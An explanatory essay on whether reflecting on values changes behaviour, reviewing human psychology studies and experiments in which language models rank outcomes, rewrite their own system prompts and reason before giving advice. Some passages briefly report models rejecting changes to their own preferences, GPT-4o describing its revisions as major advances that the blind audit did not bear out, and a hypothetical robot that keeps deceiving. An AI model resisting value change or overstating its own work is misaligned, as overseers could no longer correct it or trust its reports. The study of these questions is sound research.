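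Vaidis and colleagues also checked whether discomfort explained the shift, as the theory implies. Students who wrote in favour did feel more conflicted, but among those free to refuse, the most conflicted supported the policy least. Discomfort could still be the cause, because strong opponents might both feel worse and change less. But the students may simply have persuaded themselves by spending a few minutes thinking of arguments, much as Maio and Olson's students may have done when they wrote down their reasons for valuing helpfulness. If so, the conflict itself did little to change their attitudes.

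### What defenders of the theory say

*Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a post by the psychologists Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, points out that the replication confirmed one of its two predictions, that writing against one's attitude would change it. They argue that the other prediction failed because the comparison was weak. Students who were told to write still rated their freedom to decline near the middle of the scale, so they too may have felt responsible. The Harmon-Joneses also question the choice to replicate a 1983 paper in which only one of the two studies had found the effect, and they cite thousands of other experiments supporting the theory.

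In *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024) reanalysed the data by how free students had felt, rather than by the instructions they received. Students who wrote in favour of the policy became more favourable to it only if they reported high freedom of choice. This fits the theory, but how free students felt was not randomly assigned. In their reply, *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) suggest that students with strong views may have felt less free writing against them and also been harder to persuade. They add that the theory doesn't explain why feeling free had the opposite relationship with attitude change among students who wrote about other policies.

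Sleegers and colleagues also checked the complaint about the comparison group against earlier work. In nine experiments, the comparison group had felt even freer, and the results were still interpreted as support for the theory. The team found 104 earlier studies of this kind, with a median group size of 13.5 people. None had the 86 people per group needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which is about average for social psychology. If the effects are real but ordinary in size, many similar studies must have failed to detect them and gone unpublished.

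The replicators say they haven't disproved the theory, and they tested only one way of producing dissonance. But their evidence on choice is better than any evidence it contradicts. Writing a five-minute essay also gives people little to justify. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on the dispute, discusses cases where people had much more to justify: military conscription, fraternity hazing and a doomsday cult that Festinger studied, for which it uses the archives.

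None of the essay experiments described here tested whether the students later behaved differently. Studies of a related method, induced hypocrisy, often do measure behaviour, and Buttlar and colleagues consider the method promising. Participants publicly recommend something they already believe in, then recall times when they failed to do it. In *Inducing Hypocrisy as a Means of Encouraging Young Adults to Use Condoms* (Jeff Stone, Elliot Aronson and colleagues, 1994), students who had done both were more likely to buy condoms afterwards than students who had done only one. They would have found it awkward to abandon a value they had just urged on others, so it was easier to change their behaviour. But this study, too, had small groups.

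### From intention to action

Even if reflection changes someone's judgement, it may not change her behaviour. People who intend to exercise do so more than people who don't intend to, but that could be because those who already exercise find it easy to intend to. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran (2006), in *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?*, avoided this problem by combining 47 experimental tests in which a treatment changed people's intentions and researchers then measured their behaviour. On average, intentions changed by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36.

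If both measures follow a bell curve, the average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75 percent of the comparison group, but scored higher than only about 64 percent on behaviour. Intentions affected behaviour less when people had little control over it and when circumstances made it easy for habits to form.

A value is a further step away from behaviour than an intention is. Suppose, as an illustration, that a change in a value passes into intentions at the same rate as intentions passed into behaviour here, which is 0.36/0.66, or about 0.55. If an exercise raised the importance of kindness by 0.43 standard deviations, kind behaviour would then rise by

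0.43 × 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.13

The number of people needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size. Since an effect of 0.43 requires 86 people per group, an effect of 0.13 would require about 86 × (0.43/0.13)² ≈ 940 per group. An experiment on values with a few dozen students would probably miss an effect this small on behaviour. So if such an experiment detects a change in ratings but not in behaviour, that is little evidence that behaviour was unaffected.

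### Meat and philosophy

One way to look for an effect of reflection on behaviour is to study philosophers who have spent years on ethics. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust asked professors at American universities about several moral questions. Sixty percent of the ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 19 percent of professors outside philosophy. But the ethicists were not clearly less likely to say they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal. These were self-reports, and people who become ethicists may differ from other professors in many ways.

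In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study either the ethics of eating meat or, as a control, the ethics of giving to charity. Each group read an article, could watch a related video, and discussed the topic for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant. In a later questionnaire, 43 percent of the meat group agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29 percent of the control group.

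The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Before the class, 52 percent of purchases of at least $4.99 contained meat in both groups. Afterwards, the figure fell to 45 percent in the meat group and stayed at 52 percent in the control group. The researchers gave students food vouchers as a second measure, but too few students used them for the researchers to detect any effect.

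The drop of 7 percentage points is surprisingly large compared with the change in opinion. The class seems to have convinced an extra 14 percent of students. If they had been buying meat as often as everyone else and all of them stopped buying it on campus, the share of purchases with meat would have fallen by 0.14 × 52 ≈ 7 points, the entire observed drop. It seems unlikely that all of them stopped. More likely, students who hadn't changed their answer to the question also bought less meat, perhaps because the class had made meat less appetizing or because friends from the class ate together. Some of the drop may also be chance. The researchers said it was unclear which part of the teaching had influenced behaviour.

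*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2021) tested the most obvious explanation for the earlier drop in meat purchases, the video. In this study, 730 students read and discussed an argument for vegetarianism, and half also saw a film with footage of factory farms. Agreement that factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 to 54 percent, by about as much with the film as without it, and meat purchases fell again. Because every student studied meat ethics, the study can't show what would have happened without the class. Together, the two studies are still the best evidence here that an hour or so of ordinary argument can change what people do when they probably aren't thinking about the experiment.

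Buying lunch was a favourable case for reflection because the students could act on a new opinion by choosing another dish, even if they liked it a little less. The pretzel eater's case is harder because she has to act on her opinion when the bag is already open.

### Talking through ambivalence

Therapists have tried to help people act on harder resolutions. In motivational interviewing, which the psychologists William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed, a counsellor draws out a client's mixed feelings about a change such as drinking less. A client might say that he likes the company at the bar but is frightened about his liver. The counsellor asks more about the fear instead of arguing with him, so that the client gives most of the reasons for drinking less.

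*A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing* (Lundahl, Kunz and colleagues, 2010) combined 119 studies of a method in which a counsellor talks with people about their ambivalence. The studies covered outcomes such as drinking, smoking, drug use and exercise. The method improved outcomes by an average of 0.28 standard deviations compared with weak alternatives such as a waiting list or a leaflet. Compared with other specific treatments, its advantage was 0.09 standard deviations, which could have been chance. So the method helps a little, but treatments that don't centre on ambivalence seem to help about as much.

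Motivational interviewing also doesn't give equal time to the client's reasons for and against changing. Miller and Gary Rose (2015), in *Motivational Interviewing and Decisional Balance*, reviewed exercises in which people list both kinds of reasons and give them the same attention. Among people who were still undecided, these exercises tended to reduce commitment to change. Examining a conflict even-handedly may therefore leave it unresolved. When motivational interviewing does change what someone does, the counsellor has chosen the direction, as Rokeach's experimenter did. A mind that examines its own conflicts has no counsellor, so the direction has to come from whichever motives are active at the time.

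### Why habits outlast a change of mind

A habit forms when someone repeats an action in the same setting until the setting alone triggers it. They may have had a good reason to start, but the habit no longer depends on that reason, so reflection can remove the reason and leave the habit in place.

In *The Pull of the Past* (2011), David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues gave people at a cinema either fresh or week-old popcorn. People who seldom ate popcorn at the cinema ate much less of the stale popcorn. Those with a strong habit ate about as much stale popcorn as fresh, even though they said they didn't like the stale popcorn. They ate less of it in a meeting room, where they had no such habit. They also ate less of it in the cinema when the experimenters had them use their other hand, which interrupted the usual movement and apparently let their dislike affect how much they ate.

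Repetition builds habits and has to undo them, so a habit can be too strong for someone to start undoing it alone. In an example with invented numbers, the open bag activates the pretzel eater's habit with a strength of 10, and her concern for health opposes it with a strength of 6. An evening's reflection raises her concern to 8. Each time she leaves the bag alone, the habit loses a tenth of its strength. Three refusals would bring it to 9, then 8.1, then about 7.3, and she could then resist by herself. But she won't make the first refusal, because 10 is still more than 8. If a friend sat with her for three afternoons and held the bag, and leaving it alone under those conditions weakened the habit just as much, the same evening of reflection would be enough to change her behaviour permanently.

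The effect of reflection on a habit can depend heavily on what else happens that week. This also explains why people with the most self-control seem to do much of the work in advance. The woman can decide at her desk not to buy another bag, when her concern for health only has to outweigh the inconvenience of changing a shopping list.

### When reflecting and acting are learned separately

Some psychologists think that people have two partly separate systems of motives. Implicit motives influence what people find rewarding, though people may not be aware of them, and explicit motives are the ones people attribute to themselves. Kehr (2004) followed 82 managers and found that those with larger gaps between the two later lost more volitional strength, roughly the capacity to carry out their intentions. This loss statistically accounted for the link between such gaps and lower well-being.

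Kehr connected the result to the idea that willpower runs down with use, since a person has to push herself towards goals that her implicit motives don't support. That idea has not held up well. Sleegers and colleagues cite its multi-laboratory test as a case where hundreds of supporting experiments turned out to be weak evidence. But the managers' results can be explained without it. Someone who doesn't enjoy working towards her goals may find it harder and harder to carry them out for simpler reasons, such as discouragement.

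If a mind learned to reason about its values from arguments but learned to act from rewards, a new conclusion about its values may not change what it does. The conclusion will affect its actions if the mind consults it when choosing what to do, as Turner's robot does once its concern for diamonds influences its planning. Otherwise the mind has to change its behaviour indirectly, by avoiding the situations that activate an old heuristic or by practising something else until the heuristic weakens. If it does neither, the heuristic will persist even though the mind has rejected it.

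A heuristic can keep guiding behaviour after a mind rejects it, and whether this is good depends on the heuristic. A robot whose caution was a plain reflex might talk itself out of valuing caution and still stop at a furnace. It might also keep deceiving people after becoming convinced that it should stop. In both cases, its account of its values would be a poor guide to its behaviour. A mind that can rewrite itself could make its behaviour match its stated values at once, without practice.

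To find out whether reflection had changed the parts of a mind that produce action, researchers would have to keep the reflecting part from intervening. Someone who stops eating pretzels after reflecting on the habit may just have moved the bag to a high shelf or be watching herself closely. The researchers would need to put the bag back within reach, occupy her with something else, and give her no hint that her eating mattered. They would also need a comparison group that had reflected on a different subject.

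Having her switch hands, as in Neal and Wood's study, might separate the effect of reflection on her judgement from its effect on her habit. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that before reflecting she eats 50 grams of pretzels during a film, whichever hand she uses. If reflection changes only her judgement, she might still eat 50 grams with her usual hand but only 20 with the other, because switching hands interrupts the habit. If reflection also changes the habit, she should eat about 20 grams with either hand. Repeating the test some months later would show whether the habit had come back.

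## What language models do when they examine or rewrite their values

Researchers can test a language model in ways they can't test a person. They can ask it the same question thousands of times without it remembering the earlier times, and they can let it rewrite the instructions it works under. But a model can keep its values under reflection only if those values are consistent enough to recognize across questions, and researchers disagree about whether any model has such values.

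### Choosing between outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, collected 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed these to 23 models two at a time, in both orders, and asked which the model would prefer. Then they tried to explain each model's choices with a single utility function. Because a model's answers vary, the function gives each outcome an average score μ and a spread σ, and predicts that the model will choose x over y with probability

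P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. As an illustration with invented numbers, if x averages one point more than y and both have a spread of 1, the model should choose x about 76 percent of the time.

Such a function fitted the choices of larger models better. When Mazeika and colleagues sampled three outcomes at a time, the largest models had circular preferences in fewer than 1 percent of cases. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, these models named their highest-scoring option more than 60 percent of the time. The method also revealed preferences that models might not report. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it may deny preferring any nationality if asked directly.

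Some of the outcomes described a future in which one of the model's own preferences had reversed. Larger models were generally more likely to reject futures in which a strong preference had reversed. This resembles goal preservation, but Mazeika and colleagues caution that it doesn't show models resisting such changes. Other experiments have found that some trained models act to keep their values under some conditions.

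Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that anyone can fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices, and that the test is whether it predicts new ones. They took 100 of the outcomes and used a model to write six variations on each, three less attractive and three more so. A generator, for example, might range from very poor to excellent. They compared all seven versions with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. A model with coherent preferences should choose a better version over any given statement at least as often as a worse one, so a series of seven passes only if that rate never falls as the versions improve.

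Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5 percent of the series passed, with scores ranging from 10 to 80 percent. The lowest score came from a model trained only to predict text. Coherence did not rise steadily with size. Without reasoning, the three sizes of GPT-5.4 scored 25, 54 and 41 percent, from smallest to largest. The models could identify the better version of an item, choosing it 97 percent of the time in direct comparisons. A model might therefore prefer an excellent generator to a good one, the good one to a holiday, and the holiday to the excellent generator, forming a circle as in the ice cream example.

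The test is severe, however. Seven versions make six steps, and a model with an independent one-in-twelve chance of a dip at each step would pass only

(11/12)⁶ ≈ 59 percent

of the time, which is about the average that Ajayi and colleagues found. In another way the test is lenient. A model that rejects every version of the generator in favour of the holiday produces a flat series of zeros, which passes. The highest scorer, Claude Opus 4.6, had notably flat series. So a low score is compatible with preferences that mostly run in the right direction, and a high score may partly reflect indifference to the changes.

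Ajayi and colleagues suggest that each comparison may trigger a different response, depending on how the options are framed. A mind made of heuristics would behave this way, but ordinary error could produce many of the same dips, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Reasoning before each answer made GPT-5.4 more consistent, raising its three scores to 58, 74 and 59 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 rose only from 76 to 80 percent, and GLM-4.5 fell from 80 to 71. The gains were smallest on religion and personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues link this to real disagreement in the models' training data, but those categories contained only one and three outcomes, respectively. Since the reasoning did not continue past each answer, the gains show at most that models used their existing preferences better, not that they changed their preferences and kept the change.

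### Answers that vary around a centre

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, looked for stability in the overall pattern of answers. They put 150,000 queries based on 625 scenarios to each of 106 models, then compared the models with about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey, scoring both on Schwartz's ten values. Each model's answers varied around its own centre, and most models were further from every country than any two countries were from each other. In 11 of the 21 models they report in detail, the answers were also less spread out than those of any national group.

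That last comparison is less striking than it sounds, because it sets disagreement among different people in a country against variation in one model's answers. It would be fairer to compare the model with a single person answering many times. Zhang and colleagues also report that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, when given a set of subjective emoji-prediction questions five times, answered more than half of them inconsistently, though this is little evidence about values.

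The form of a question can change which values a model seems to have. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, gave five families of small open models 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether Emma should make her health status public. The models first chose an action. Separately, they wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with the values most important to them. The values inferred from the choices correlated only weakly with those inferred from the arguments. Training the models to be assistants improved the match modestly. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found that no single utility function could reproduce six models' estimates of what a person would pay for flights, apartments and hotels. However, those estimates concern another person's preferences, which a model could judge poorly while having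 steady preferences of its own.

Models therefore seem to have recognizable leanings, but exactly how they rank their values depends on how the question is asked. An experiment could reasonably test whether a model still favours honesty. Detecting a drop in honesty's rank from second to fourth would be much harder.

### Preferences that do not motivate

Even a consistent ranking of outcomes may not influence a model's behavior outside the test that produced it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose between outcomes such as saving lives in different countries or adopting different policies. A utility function fitted to some of the choices predicted 94.4 percent of the others. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and translated Chinese, for a supposed competition. According to each prompt, a sponsor would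 fund a certain outcome if the entry won. The model had ranked that outcome high in one version of the prompt and low in the other.

Three judging models compared the two entries without seeing the prize. Entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the time, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 48.7 to 53.6, so the prize made no clear difference. When Zhou and Ackerman added a plea about the importance of doing well, the entries written with it won 76.8 percent of the time, which shows that the writing models were capable of better work.

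The models may simply have treated the prize as fictional. But when the prize would fund something harmful, they wrote worse entries, which won 40.5 percent of the time against entries written with no prize at stake. Developers had probably trained the models to oppose the harmful causes Zhou and Ackerman picked. That aversion changed what the models wrote, while a ranking that appeared only when researchers asked for it did not. By the definition used here, the aversion is closer to being a value, because it influenced the models in more than one kind of situation.

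### Letting a model rewrite its own instructions

Most assistants read a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before every conversation. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models write their own system prompts, starting from an empty one. In each round, the model read its current prompt, drafted a new one, held test conversations with a copy of itself that used the draft, and wrote down what it found. It could then adopt the draft, leaving a message for the next version about what had changed and why, or declare that it was finished.

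Stroganov gave the models one of three instructions. In the first, he gave them no goal and told them they could stop immediately. In the second, he told them to make themselves happier, and in the third, to make themselves better. He left the models to decide what "happier" and "better" meant. He ran each combination three times, for a total of 54 runs and 3,727 test conversations. Runs normally ended after 20 rounds if the model hadn't stopped, but he let one GPT-4o run continue to 101.

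| Model | Stopped: no goal | Stopped: happier | Stopped: better | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 67% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 44% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 11% |

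Most of the Claude runs ended by the third version of the prompt, and none went past the tenth. Claude Opus rejected 72 percent of its own drafts, and its output in several runs included the question of whether it was improving anything or just "rearranging deck chairs". GPT-4o rejected fewer than 4 percent of its drafts.

The models that didn't stop differed in how they continued. GPT-4o kept the same outline and replaced the adjectives, changing "Enhanced" to "Unbounded" and "Adaptive" to "Dynamic". Grok added items to a list, and at one point described adding "health literacy" as "a genuine step forward". GPT-5.1, trying to be happier, gave itself one permission after another, including permission to stop, until one of its prompts reached 2,813 words.

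Gemini moved in a rough circle. In one of its happiness runs, it became the Weaver, then switched to the Gardener because a tapestry doesn't grow, and then to the Resonator because managing a garden is a burden. It next became the Prism, and a few rounds later it was the Weaver again. This is much like the agent that keeps swapping flavours of ice cream, except that Gemini lost nothing it cared about by switching, so it had no reason to stop.

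A model might stop because it has examined its values and endorsed them, or because its training taught it to wrap up tasks promptly. Grok always stopped when it had no goal or was trying to be happier, but never when it was trying to be better, even though the model and its training were the same. The three runs where it was trying to be better ended only when they hit a technical limit after 18 or 19 rounds. This may just be because "better" is a goal with no obvious end.

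### Which stated values survived

Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared as values in the final prompts of at least five of each model's nine runs, and usually in the first version too. In the run of 101 rounds, typically about 30 percent of the distinct words in GPT-4o's prompt were new each round, but the prompt kept mentioning these values. When the models had no goal, none of their 134 prompts contained words for domination, deception or seeking power, and they mentioned harm only as something to avoid. These results don't support Herd's worry that a model might reason its way to dangerous goals, though nobody asked the models how they would act if they ran the world.

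Particular values came and went. Stroganov tracked words for honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty, and found that 22 of the 54 runs dropped at least one of these groups at some point. In one happiness run, Claude Sonnet cut its prompt from 371 words to 188, 73, 50 and finally 8: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." The cuts removed its words for helpfulness and uncertainty. It argued that instructions for applying values were unnecessary because the values produce the right behaviour by themselves. No other model came closer to the systematizing that Ngo describes. GPT-5.1 and Grok made their lists longer instead.

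The question a model started from also affected what it wrote. On average, 99 percent of the prompts models wrote when trying to be better mentioned the user, compared with 31 percent when they were trying to be happier. Several of the models trying to be happier hardly brought up helping the user, so they weren't weighing it and rejecting it. In the same way, the pretzel eater doesn't think about her desire for pretzels when she is at her desk.

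Final prompts from runs of the same model were more alike than those from different models. Stroganov measured the overlap between the value words in two final prompts on a scale from 0 to 1. It averaged 0.59 for two runs of the same model and 0.48 for runs of different models. He also asked five of the models to describe their values without any rewriting. Each model's final prompts were closer to its own description than to the other models' descriptions, though sometimes only slightly. When rewriting, each model seems mostly to have put into words what training had already made it inclined to say.

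### The blind audit

Stroganov also tested whether rewriting changed what the models did, using the runs in which they tried to be better. He took questions that the models had used to test their drafts and had each model answer them again, once with the old prompt and once with the new. The same model, using the old prompt, then judged which answer was better without knowing which was which. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and a verdict counted only if it was the same both times. He left out Gemini because it was no longer available.

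| Model | Comparisons | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-4o described its revisions as major advances but couldn't reliably tell the resulting answers apart. GPT-5.1 preferred the answers from its old prompts more than twice as often as those from its new ones. In 631 notes and explanations, no model mentioned that an apparent improvement might be due to chance.

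The Claude models did better mainly because their totals include the first prompt they wrote, which the audit compared with an empty prompt. Together they made only three later changes, which gave six comparisons. Two favoured the new prompt, two favoured the old one, and two showed no reliable difference. These are too few to show whether the later changes helped.

The audit also measured the quality of answers, so it can't establish whether the models' values stayed the same in practice. Two answers could be equally good even if one were franker. All of Stroganov's evidence about values comes from the text of the prompts.

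A more basic limit is that the models changed only their prompts. Their weights, the learned numbers that determine how a network responds, stayed the same. It is as if the pretzel eater could rewrite the note on her fridge every evening but not change her craving. If the note still recommends health after 101 evenings, that may only be because the same woman writes it each time. In a mind that can change its weights, small changes could build up from one version to the next. Messages between versions gave these models a little memory, but what they learned in one round changed nothing else about them.

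Each combination had three runs, so one different outcome would change its percentage by 33 points. The providers' hidden instructions may explain some of the differences between models. Claude models also sorted much of the text into categories and helped write the paper. All the developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

### Whether reasoning brings conduct into line

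If a model's reasoning reliably guided what it did, values that survived reflection would also show up in its conduct. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) tested this with 4,941 situations in which someone asks for advice. For each situation, the model first stated whether good advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of Schwartz's ten values. It then gave the advice twice, once immediately and once after reasoning in four steps. Another model judged which values the advice encouraged or discouraged.

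Suppose a man asks a model whether to leave a steady job and travel. The model writes that good advice should encourage self-direction, but its answer covers only pensions and savings. Rakshit and colleagues use the term "pseudo-deliberation" for reasoning that appeals to a value but doesn't produce an answer that reflects it.

They tested GPT-4o on every situation and compared it with three other models on about 500 of them. The scores below, from 0 to 1, measure how well the advice matched the stated values.

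| Model | Immediate answer | After reasoning | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.303 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.307 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.302 |

Reasoning widened the gap between stated values and advice in three models and narrowed it slightly in Gemini-3-Flash, but the effects were small. Rakshit and colleagues also measured the distance between the two, counting one step from "encourage" to "neutral" and two from "encourage" to "discourage". Over the full set of situations, reasoning raised GPT-4o's distance from 0.1685 to 0.1785 of the 20-step maximum. This is an increase from about 3.4 steps to 3.6, or one extra step in every five conversations.

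The scoring may exaggerate the gap in both conditions. It counts any value the advice doesn't mention as neutral, so a model that endorses six values and gives a short answer about two of them appears to have abandoned the other four. The scoring model's labels also agreed only moderately well with people's. The models had stated their values for the specific situation they were advising on, so the gap can't be explained as a good adviser departing from general principles when a case calls for it.

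GPT-4o's advice didn't reflect all the values it mentioned in its reasoning. Excitement, power and achievement often dropped out, while security and the welfare of all people were more likely to remain. Rakshit and colleagues suggest that training for socially acceptable answers may filter out the values that dropped out. If so, learned tendencies shaped the final answer regardless of what the reasoning had considered. When they tried to close the gap, rewriting the finished advice worked better than correcting the reasoning and having the model answer again. These models' reasoning seems to have influenced their answers only weakly, much as people's intentions only partly change their behaviour.

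Reasoning improved GPT-5.4's consistency in Ajayi and colleagues' experiment because the model reasoned about the same two options it was choosing between. Giving advice is more like a model's ordinary conduct, where it has to apply its values to something it is writing for another person. The gap may be smaller in newer models, since Gemini-3-Flash was the most recent of the four that Rakshit and colleagues tested, but one model is too few to establish a trend.

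### What these results favour

The evidence best supports the view that a model's stated values can differ from its learned tendencies. Models' rankings predicted their choices but not their effort, their advice did not reflect some values mentioned in their reasoning, and GPT-4o rewrote its prompt a hundred times without noticeably changing its answers. If such a model keeps its stated values after reflection, that is only weak evidence that its other heuristics have survived.

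Stroganov's results fit Turner's expectation that values persist, but they also fit the simpler explanation that unchanged weights kept producing the same statements. No model had to protect a value from a change that threatened it. Soares is right that the starting question affects which values come up, although each model's training clearly affected its results whatever the question was. The results are mixed for Ngo's view, since one model simplified its values dramatically while others kept adding to theirs. None of the three views has strong support, because no experiment here let a model's reflection change its motives.

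### An experiment on weights and behaviour

Researchers who can change a model's weights could run a more decisive experiment. They would use rewards to train the model to warn customers about faults when it works in a shop, and to keep colleagues' confidences when it works in an office. These habits conflict when a colleague confides that a product is faulty and a customer then asks about it.

Copies of the model would examine both habits and write examples of how their successors should behave. The researchers would train each copy on its own examples and repeat this process for many rounds so that changes could accumulate in the weights. Some copies would start each round by thinking about the shop, some about the office, and some about both. One comparison group would examine the habits without being trained afterwards, and another would train on its own examples about something unrelated.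 The researchers would then give every copy ordinary-looking work in both settings, along with cases where the habits conflict.

| View | In the shop and the office | When the habits conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Turner: values protect themselves and bargain | Both habits survive | A stable compromise gives weight to both |
| Soares: the way conflicts are resolved matters most | Either habit may disappear | The result depends on where the copy began |
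| Ngo: simpler values absorb earlier ones | Both habits change wherever a broader rule disagrees with them | The broader rule decides |

The copies that reflected without training would show whether reflection alone affects behavior. If they listed new priorities but behaved as before, only their stated values would have changed.

A habit that disappears from a copy's behaviour may still be present in its weights. To find out, the researchers could teach the copy the habit again and count the examples it needs. Suppose the original model needed 1,000 examples. If the copy relearns the habit after 50, its weights had kept most of what it had learned, but if it needs about 1,000 again, the habit was gone from the weights too.

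The researchers would also have to check which version endorses the change. They could show each final copy how it used to behave and offer to restore its old weights, then show the original model how that copy turned out. If the copy declines but the original rejects what it would become, the copy's new values may be stable, but they have drifted from the original's.

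## How far evidence from people applies to artificial minds

Until researchers run an experiment like that, the longest record of minds examining their own values comes from people. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on brain-like learning systems, describes a dispute about how much we can learn about AI from people. One side reasons from the theory of rational agents and expects powerful AIs to seek power ruthlessly. The other side points out that people and language models can obviously behave in other ways.

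### The case for studying people

Some alignment theorists approached the problem of making an AI want diamonds by starting from AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computing power. Turner thinks they should have started with people who like diamonds. Such people exist, so something in their brains and surroundings made them care about diamonds, and researchers can try to find out what. Nothing guarantees that anything like an idealized agent could exist. Turner credits Pope with the habit of asking how people get past any given problem in alignment.

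Learned values can survive reflection, at least in humans. Many people question their values, sometimes for years, and still love their families and keep their promises.

Turner, posting as TurnTrout, also denies that this is a single case. He argues that people's values differ from what their own reward systems reward, and that this has happened "billions of times in slightly different learning setups". That is a large sample for studying how upbringing and experience affect values. But all these people had similar brains and none could rewrite their own, so the sample includes no mind that examined its values and could then change them at will.

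A commenter on Turner's argument similarly objected that human values aren't particularly stable. In the commenter's view, people are limited, and they call whatever stays the same within those limits their "values". The commenter predicted that if people could modify themselves freely and become far more intelligent, other parts of them would prove stable, probably not including much of what they value now. This prediction is a guess, but evidence from ordinary people can't rule it out.

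Another commenter thought that people treat one another well partly because they have similar power. They treat animals much worse, and someone who had always been able to destroy any opponent might treat people badly too. A defender of Turner's argument replied that no bird can lift a ton, but the principles of bird flight allow aircraft that can. Until researchers understand why some people care about weaker creatures, they can't know whether the mechanism would work in a more powerful mind.

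Pope would go further and have AIs form values, as far as possible, by the same process as people. On AXRP he compared alignment to reproducing a painting. A photograph captures the colours more exactly, but a person who paints a second picture also reproduces things nobody thought to measure, such as the texture of the brushstrokes. He prefers the second method because nobody can list everything that matters in human values. He thinks current AI is already fairly close to it, because brains and language models both learn mainly by prediction and less from reward. But an AI that learned its values as people do might also inherit whatever makes people's values drift.

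### Whether uncertainty about values is normal

If AIs learn as people do, they should also be unsure what they value. Pope argues that this uncertainty is normal for any sophisticated system trained by reinforcement, rather than a flaw that evolution left in people.

Pope imagines a three-layer network rewarded for manipulating people, solving maths problems and helping people. Each layer handles one of these tasks, and each reward changes only the layer that earned it. The maths layer then learns nothing from rewards for helping, and the network acts on a consensus among three layers with very different values. Real networks don't divide so neatly, so Pope expects a continuous spread of overlapping tendencies. Each time a mind examines its values, it draws one sample from this spread, which may differ from the last. He thinks a value has no single true version, just as no single number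 captures a whole bell curve.

On this view, a mind that ranks its values differently on Monday and Tuesday may not have changed. Language models' answers fit this description because they vary around a recognizable centre, though ordinary error could produce the same pattern. It would also be risky for such a mind to make one ranking permanent. For example, a mind might rank honesty above kindness seven times out of ten and below it the other three (the numbers are invented). If it asks itself once and makes the answer permanent, it has a 30 percent chance of choosing the less common ranking. Even if it chooses the more common one, it will now put honesty first every time instead of seven times out of ten.

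Pope expects such systems to develop something like moral philosophy as well. Someone whose ordinary rules against stealing and killing don't settle which charity to support might consider utilitarianism. Her old shards would lose influence if the new theory also governed the cases they already handle, so they lead her to look for cases where the theory conflicts with them, and then to alter it, restrict it to new questions, or reject it. This would make reflection fairly conservative. Ngo's utilitarians are a problem for the account, because they accept conclusions that go strongly against their old intuitions.

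### Heritable values

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, thinks shard theory is wrong about people. In *The heritability of human values* (2022), he argues that it treats the newborn mind as nearly a blank slate, with a few crude rewards from which experience builds everything else. He cites a 2015 analysis of studies covering more than 14 million pairs of twins and 17,804 physical and psychological traits, which put average heritability at 0.49. He puts the heritability of political values at about 40 percent. Growing up in the same home usually had little effect. Heritability also tends to rise between childhood and adulthood, whereas Miller thinks shard theory implies that it should fall.

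Heritability is a ratio of two amounts of variation across a population. In the simplest model it is

heritability = genetic variation / (genetic variation + variation from experience)

Suppose genes and experience each contribute 4 units of variation in some value, so its heritability is 4/8 = 0.5. If schooling becomes more uniform and the variation from experience falls to 2, heritability rises to 4/6 ≈ 0.67. Nobody's genes have changed and people still learn the value as before, so high heritability is compatible with learning.

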